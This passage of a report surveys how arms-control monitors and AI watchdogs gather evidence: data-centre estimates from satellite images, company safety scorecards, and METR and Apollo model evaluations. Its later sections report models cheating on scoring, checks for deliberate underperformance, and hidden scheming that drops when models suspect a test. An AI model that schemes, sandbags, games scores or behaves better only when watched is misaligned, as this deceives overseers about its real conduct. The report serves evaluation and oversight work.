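These figures do not measure the Monitor's own budget, but its researchers get much of their information from people who clear mines and treat survivors, so closing such programmes probably leaves them with less to report. The number of casualties they recorded still rose by 10 percent in 2025, to 6,929.

### What a written treaty gives a monitor

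The Monitor can use the treaty's definitions instead of inventing its own standard. A Russian MON-50 mine, for example, is legal under the treaty if a soldier sets it off by command, but banned if a victim sets it off by pulling a tripwire. The treaty also sets clear deadlines. Greece had to destroy its stockpile by 1 March 2008 and still had mines in 2025, so it is clearly late. A clear standard does not guarantee compliance. Greece began sending mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the work paused the following year.

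The treaty's members meet regularly, so the Monitor has an audience and governments know when to have an answer ready. Members that cannot clear their land of mines in time must ask the others for an extension. As of October, thirteen had asked for one in 2025, and the Monitor could point out that Argentina was the only one of them without a multi-year work plan.

Members can also demand explanations from each other. Thailand did this on 24 July 2025, when it asked the UN secretary-general to seek clarification from Cambodia about the border mines. Cambodia replied in October. Only states can make these requests under the treaty, so a private monitor can supply evidence but has to persuade a government to act on it.

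A government can leave the Mine Ban Treaty, but it cannot rewrite it alone the way an AI company can rewrite its voluntary commitments. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal because of the threat from Russia, and Finland followed in April. Landmine Monitor pointed out that in January 2024 Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving, and that in December 2024 Estonia's military commander had seen no need to leave. This was useful evidence for opponents of withdrawal, but all five withdrawals still took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. After Lebanon joined in 2026, the treaty had 162 members.

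Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until its war with Russia ended. It argued that the invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it joined. Landmine Monitor replied that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and does not let a state withdraw during a war. The text supports the Monitor's case, but the Monitor cannot enforce the treaty.

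When a country withdraws from the treaty, the Monitor also loses some of its evidence. Before withdrawing, Finland declared that it kept more than 12,000 antipersonnel mines for training and research. It plans to start making new ones, and the treaty no longer obliges it to report how many it has.

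## AI trackers that work from public evidence

AI trackers follow AI development using material that anyone can obtain, so they need no agreement with the companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of data centres from satellite pictures and building permits, much as private analysts estimated the number of centrifuges at Natanz. Other trackers grade companies' disclosures or check whether companies have kept their promises. Most of these promises are voluntary, unlike the treaty obligations that Landmine Monitor follows.

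### From cooling fans to computing capacity

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so analysts can use its cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need images in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres or less.

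Permits provide some details that the pictures don't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a builder in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Companies sometimes announce a site's power or number of chips.

If nobody has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch estimates the computing capacity in four steps:

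1. Analysts measure the cooling units and estimate how much heat each can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
2. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment.
3. They divide the IT power by what one chip needs, including its share of the server and network. In one common type of Nvidia server, the chips themselves account for only about 57 percent of the IT power.
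4. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

The third step requires knowing which chips are inside, and satellite images don't show that. Epoch usually infers the chip type from its estimates of what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

Epoch's cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, because the heat a unit removes depends on how the operator runs it. In practice, its estimates have been closer than that. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, while the water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, its model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that value. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using the same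 reference data, so errors may be larger at new sites. Epoch thinks 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) describe three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four apparently complete buildings, with an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power in total.

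A finished building may still be empty. Cottier and Bye found signs of activity at three of the four finished buildings, such as what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Coloured "ghosts" in the pictures also showed that some fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, adds that cars were parked outside one building by May 2026. Epoch also reduced the site's capacity from 286 megawatts to about 217, to match a report that about 76 percent of the area's server racks were in use. The three working buildings have 170 of those megawatts.

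Cottier and Bye concluded from Huawei's estimated chip sales that these buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs provide roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. The total for both models is about 81,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX's AI division, which grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its capacity at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 7 percent as much. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the confidence interval for Horinger runs from 3 to 13 percent of that capacity. Cottier and Bye's statement that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity is therefore probably true, but not certain. The broader conclusion is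 safer, since Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large even at the top of the interval.

Part of the gap comes from the chips. By Epoch's figures, Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 uses about 0.85, so Huawei needs roughly two and a half times as much power for the same computing capacity. Comparing the sites by power alone would therefore make Horinger look much closer to Colossus 2 in computing capacity than it is.

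It is also hard to infer much about a whole country from one site. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

### Checking the estimates against later evidence

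In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Epoch's pictures showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX's filing before its public share sale, which Friedman (2026) dates to 20 May in *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, provided firmer evidence. According to Epoch's summary, the filing described two groups of chips drawing about 430 megawatts and a "next phase of expansion" of more than 400 megawatts. Even with a generous allowance for cooling and other overheads, the two groups would have needed only about 700 megawatts, so SpaceX's own filing supported Epoch, which was right that Colossus 2 had not reached one gigawatt.

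The filing also allows a narrower check of the cooling method. Epoch had counted 121 chillers at the site in a picture from September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX gave the first group's power as about 210 megawatts, which Epoch raises to 239 to include other computing equipment. Epoch's estimate was 5 to 16 percent too low, which is a good result for a method based on satellite images. Its later figures for Colossus 2 are weaker evidence for the method because they draw on the filing.

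Epoch's forecasts have been less accurate than its measurements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted that Colossus 2 would pass one gigawatt of total power in February 2026 and that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, would do so in July. Epoch's later records, with its usual allowance for overheads at such sites, imply that Colossus 2 passed that level between early April and mid-June, and Abilene only around the start of November. Construction schedules often slip, so permits and company plans are poor evidence of when a building will be ready.

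Epoch has also had to correct errors of interpretation. It once estimated that a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin could use 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which can remove much more heat.

Epoch AI's public log of such changes, *AI data centers updates*, records that on 6 November 2026 Epoch lowered its estimate of Horinger's capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000. Its estimate of Wuhu's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Most of the Wuhu cut came from assuming a mix of four chip types instead of only 910Cs. The guess about which chips are inside is often the weakest part of these estimates, and sharper images would not improve it.

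The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a rival model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying clients. Epoch's method is public, so outsiders can recount the fans and challenge the arithmetic, although the federation found that Epoch gave too little detail about how to read the satellite images. Epoch buys some of its images from Vantor, one of the American suppliers that restricted images of the Middle East in 2026, so a similar restriction could cut off part of its evidence.

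### What pictures of a data centre cannot show

A satellite picture of a data center cannot show which model a company is training, how capable it is or what safeguards it has. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The number of chips limits how much computing a company can do there, but the results also depend on how well the company uses them. Making a model safer need not change how the building looks from above.

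The pictures often do not show who is using a site, because AI companies rent capacity from other firms, usually on secret terms. A large part of the work at Colossus 2, for example, was for Anthropic rather than the building's owner. Anthropic's use of the site became known through company announcements and the SpaceX filing, in which Friedman found a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites.

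The estimates are therefore most useful for questions about scale, such as whether export controls have kept China's computing capacity behind or whether a chief executive is exaggerating. If a government limited very large training runs, the estimates would also help it enforce the limit by showing where such runs could take place. Questions about a company's conduct need other evidence.

### The AI Safety Index

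The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes report cards on AI companies about twice a year. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covered nine companies. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. They used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

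| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds.

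Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and xAI got an F with 0.65, when a D- required 0.7. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether one strict reviewer pulled a score below the cutoff.

The larger gaps are more informative, but they partly reflect how open companies are. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify most of what companies report and has to assume official statements are true. A company with good private practices would do badly if it documented them poorly, and one that wrote persuasive reports could do better than it deserved.

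Two of the 37 indicators also reward cooperation with the institute itself. One is for completing the institute's survey, and the other is for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Even two such indicators make it easier for a company with poor grades to dismiss the whole index as part of a campaign.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several panel members already had strong concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed the year before. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but OpenAI could reasonably object to her grading it. Publishing the individual grades would let readers see whether she was harsher than the others.

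The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises firms for publishing their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), which lets customers add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to indicators such as whether a firm protects its safeguards from later training by users. But publishing weights does not explain why Mistral had no full safety framework and no published account of who is responsible for safety.

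There is little evidence that the index has changed companies' behaviour. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he has an interest in saying so. Participation did rise. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had answered for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five did so again in 2026, although xAI stopped.

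Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The institute itself notes that several companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Those laws are at least as likely as a poor grade to explain the updates. The four companies that weakened their pause promises did so despite the index.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

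The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, measures only how much a company tells the public about its models. The researchers give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. These cover topics such as where the training data came from, how much computing a model needed and what the company pays people who label data.

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, gave ten developers an average score of 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same indicators six months later, and the average rose to 58. The researchers had searched for public information for the first edition, but for the second they asked the companies to report on themselves. The companies each disclosed new information on an average of more than 16 indicators. This is the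 clearest evidence that any of these scorecards had an effect, because the researchers asked for specific facts and then published the answers. The effect was on disclosure, however, and a company can disclose a dangerous practice without stopping it.

The improvement did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40 and finds companies especially secretive about training data and computing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

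The 18-point drop in the average score probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. These changes make the index more relevant to current models but weaken the comparison with 2024. Separating their effect from the actual decline would require scoring the same companies in both years on the indicators that did not change.

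### AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project

Unlike the Nuclear Notebook, the scorecard AI Lab Watch depended largely on the time of one independent researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran it. It assessed what leading companies were doing to prevent catastrophic risks. He also ran a companion site that examined the companies' claims about the safety of particular models. The Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in its own index, but had to add newer work because Stein-Perlman had last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025.

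The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, records what companies promised and compares it with what they did. It also watches company websites for policy changes, since a company may replace an old version without announcing it. The group can do this without special access by comparing dated copies of the pages.

One of the Midas Project's trackers followed the commitments that 16 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI had published only a draft by then and said it would have a revised version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that xAI had missed this deadline, and xAI published its framework in August. The pressure may have helped, but xAI also had customers and regulators to satisfy, and no public evidence shows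 why it acted when it did.

A promise is easier to enforce once a law makes it binding. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity ability. It argued that the release broke a new California law requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows a weakness in tracking promises, because the company being watched wrote the disputed wording and can say what it meant.

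### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's independence came into question in January 2025 because of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it had introduced in November 2024. Epoch kept the problems secret so that companies could not train their models on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. The same day, Epoch disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the work.

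An Epoch contractor then wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who supplied problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Some might have refused to take part if they had known. OpenAI had also seen most of the problems and solutions, which gave it an advantage over its competitors even if it never trained on them.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around when o3 launched, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them to allow an independent check.

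The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between this and OpenAI's announced score does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably given the earlier model more computing time, and Epoch was using an updated set of problems. Even so, the gap illustrated why a customer's announcement of its own score was a poor substitute for the benchmark maker's test.

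Epoch's secrecy about the funding for FrontierMath did more damage than the funding itself. Many watchdogs take money from parties with an interest in their work, as Landmine Monitor does from governments, and readers can allow for this if they know about it. Readers also have to take a secret benchmark on trust more than a data centre estimate, because outsiders cannot examine most of the problems. Epoch's role in FrontierMath is a good reason to ask who funds its other work, but outsiders can still check its data centre estimates against public evidence, such as the number of chillers in Memphis.

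### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. It sent them during a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional business.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home during dinner. He said OpenAI wanted Encode's private messages about California's AI safety bill, as well as any links to Musk. Johnston said The Midas Project was subpoenaed for its communications with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the company's restructuring.

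OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that several groups began opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, a direct competitor. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit.

The explanation is reasonable for questions about funding. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and a company facing a rival in court can legitimately ask whether the rival is paying its critics. The explanation is weaker for Encode and The Midas Project, which both said Musk did not fund them. It also does not justify asking for messages about a state bill or a list of the journalists a group has spoken to. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, also publicly questioned the company's conduct.

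A subpoena can harm a small group even if it has nothing to hide. The group has to pay lawyers, and former employees may stop talking to it if they think the company could obtain their messages. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after the subpoena. Trackers that use only public evidence do not need a company's permission, but a company with enough lawyers can still make their work expensive.

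## Outside tests of AI models

A satellite picture can show how much cooling a data centre has, but not what its models can do. AI evaluators, the organisations that test models or review companies' safety claims, find this out by giving models tasks and seeing how they perform. The best-known measure from these tests is the time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023.

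### What queries can reveal

An evaluator with only query access sends the model a task and sees the result. A model that breaks into a test server plainly has the ability to do it, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

Evaluators try to get a model's best performance before they score it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff connect the model to software for running commands, adjust this setup on practice tasks, and then run the model six times on each test task. They also look for cheating, such as a model exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

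### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest took people a second or so. One 56-minute task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The method has three steps:

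1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt counts for less. It used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, but had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.
2. Each model attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

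The formula for the curve is:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's time horizon. The number *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is one half, so the horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

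Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, using natural logarithms. Its chance of success on the curve is 80 percent for a 30-minute task, 50 percent for a two-hour task and 20 percent for an eight-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

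A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

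### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95 percent confidence interval 166 to 240). They trusted this trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together.

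In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the test, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, which brought the total to 228. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

The estimates became much less certain as models improved:

| Model | Horizon | Confidence interval |
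|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026). She explains that models could by then do nearly everything in the test, leaving few failures to show where their limits were. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

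METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from o3's level, it would have reached only about 11 hours by October 2026. The old and new tasks differ, but the gap between 11 hours and a working week is large enough to suggest that progress sped up.

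The update also included tasks that a program cannot easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing evaluations, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while all models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

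### Objections to the measure

Critics have complained that the test has too few long tasks. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Most of the human completion times in the November version are also estimates. METR acknowledges both problems. Timing long tasks is expensive because each attempt at a week-long task means paying a professional for a week.

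*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR ignores failed human attempts, but people who gave up on a task might have needed longer than those who finished it. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which supports METR's view that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, the doubling time could also be wrong.

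The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

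Critics also complain that nearly all the original tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen and menus. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizons, so "a two-hour horizon" means little unless one also names the kind of work.

Even within software, the human times come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task rated at two hours might take an experienced insider 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of the human in these comparisons as a new employee or a freelancer.

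Ramez Naam makes the broadest criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the models' time horizons on that work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal's summary. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Some of the gap comes from comparing different things, because Naam had to estimate the METR figures for these models from a separate capability index and employees' tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge. METR never said its horizons applied to such work, and it had already reported that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam's criticism is stronger against people who read the chart as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers than against METR itself.

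Many people use METR's chart to forecast AI progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for policymakers. Forecasts based on the chart have sometimes been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra used the trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

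### What an outside test misses

Testing a model before release gives the public an earlier warning. But Charnock and colleagues found that some deadlines were less than a week, which is too short for METR's usual routine even if nothing goes wrong.

Evaluators usually test a model when it is nearly ready for sale. By then, the company's staff may have used it, or an earlier version with fewer safeguards, for months. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. For example, someone could steal it, or it could cause harm while working on the company's own systems.

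Outsiders also cannot learn from queries how many copies of a model a company runs, what it lets them do or whether anyone checks their work. METR has studied such questions only through much closer access to the companies, in some cases by sending staff to work with their internal systems.

Even a test of ability may need the company's help. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had to consider whether the model was deliberately underperforming. It used another AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped show that this was unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. An ordinary customer could not have obtained those answers, and METR had to trust that they were true.

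### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. This is a bigger problem for tests of honesty than for tests of skill, where the model usually has no reason to underperform. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, specialises in honesty tests. It looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

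In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo, working with OpenAI, reported that a new kind of training had greatly reduced hidden misbehaviour in two models. In o3, the rate fell from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They misbehaved less when the researchers altered this reasoning to indicate that it was a test, and more when the researchers altered it to indicate that it was not. The training might therefore have made the models more honest, better at spotting tests, or both.

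Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo considered the results weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because better experiments would have taken much longer. Anthropic published this outcome, which was better than presenting the lack of flagrant misbehaviour as reassurance.

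This weakness has no close parallel in the earlier cases. Monitoring by American seismologists did not change how the rock under Kazakhstan vibrated. A government can hide a weapon from inspectors, but an AI model may itself respond to being tested. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by using records of real work, but a capable model may still detect small differences. If it does not write that it may be in a test, someone who sees only its answers cannot tell whether it has detected one.

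### Deeper access and its risks

Deeper access would help with part of this problem. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The fullest, white-box access, lets evaluators search the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test, or train it further to bring out abilities it did not show. Neither method is certain to work, but both give evaluators something to check besides the model's output.

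Companies have reasons to hesitate. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for RUSI, identify seven security risks of letting outsiders in:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities by someone who has studied it
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen login details
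- access that stays open after the work is over

The paper compares these risks with six types of access, ranging from sending the model simple queries to examining its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. This comparison is more useful than a general warning about security, because a company can respond to a particular risk, for instance by setting an end date for access. The paper also assigns each precaution to the company, the evaluator or both.

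Google supported the project and staff of AI companies joined its workshops, so the paper partly reflects the concerns of those who would have to grant access. But evaluators face real risks too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they got no sensitive information. A similar theft from an evaluator with white-box access could be far more serious.

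The names of the access levels can cause confusion because researchers define them differently. Hurel and colleagues count a limited view of a model's internal activity as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count access to internal activity as white-box. A company that promises "grey-box access" could therefore meet one definition but not the other. Hurel and colleagues recommend that everyone agree on common terms.

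In 2024, AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard project, found that the leading companies gave outside evaluators little access to models before release. By 2026, METR was regularly publishing summaries of pre-release tests, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Government institutes had also begun testing models regularly. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, some of them after release.

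### Who pays the evaluators

METR gets most of its funding from donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends partly on the companies' help. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. Running a powerful model about a thousand times on long tasks is expensive, and a company that disliked METR's findings could stop helping.

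In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It plans to use the money to study what AI can do without supervision, assess risks at companies and investigate incidents, among other things. The money should let METR pay for more of its own computing and keep operating if it loses any one company's goodwill. METR will still need a company's consent to get early access to its models.

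Apollo also sells products that monitor AI agents. The sales give it income that does not come from donors, and it may learn from customers about problems that laboratory tests would miss. But because it sells protection against misbehaving AI, Apollo gains when people worry about it, and AI developers are possible customers. Neither fact shows that Apollo has slanted a result. Its refusal to assess Opus 4.6 counts slightly in its favour, since an alarming finding might have helped sales and a reassuring one might have pleased Anthropic.

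### Protecting people who test in good faith

Most people who test released models have no agreement with the company. To find out whether a model will help build a weapon, they have to ask it to, which usually breaks the terms of use. The company may close their accounts, and in the United States testers may also be sued under laws against computer hacking or breaking digital locks.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for outside testing of AI models, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. Companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. They would also promise not to shut those people out. To keep that second promise they could, for example, let a university or another trusted body vet researchers, or give those who lose their accounts an independent appeal. Companies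 have made similar promises for years to people who look for ordinary security flaws.

A criminal's questions can look just like a researcher's. Vetting would help, though it could also favour people at well-known institutions. Some companies run their own programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in.

Changing the law may not be enough. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, because it found too little evidence that the ban was the obstacle to their work. Many of the obstacles were closed accounts and terms of use, which the companies can change themselves.

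## Evaluators given employee-like access in 2026

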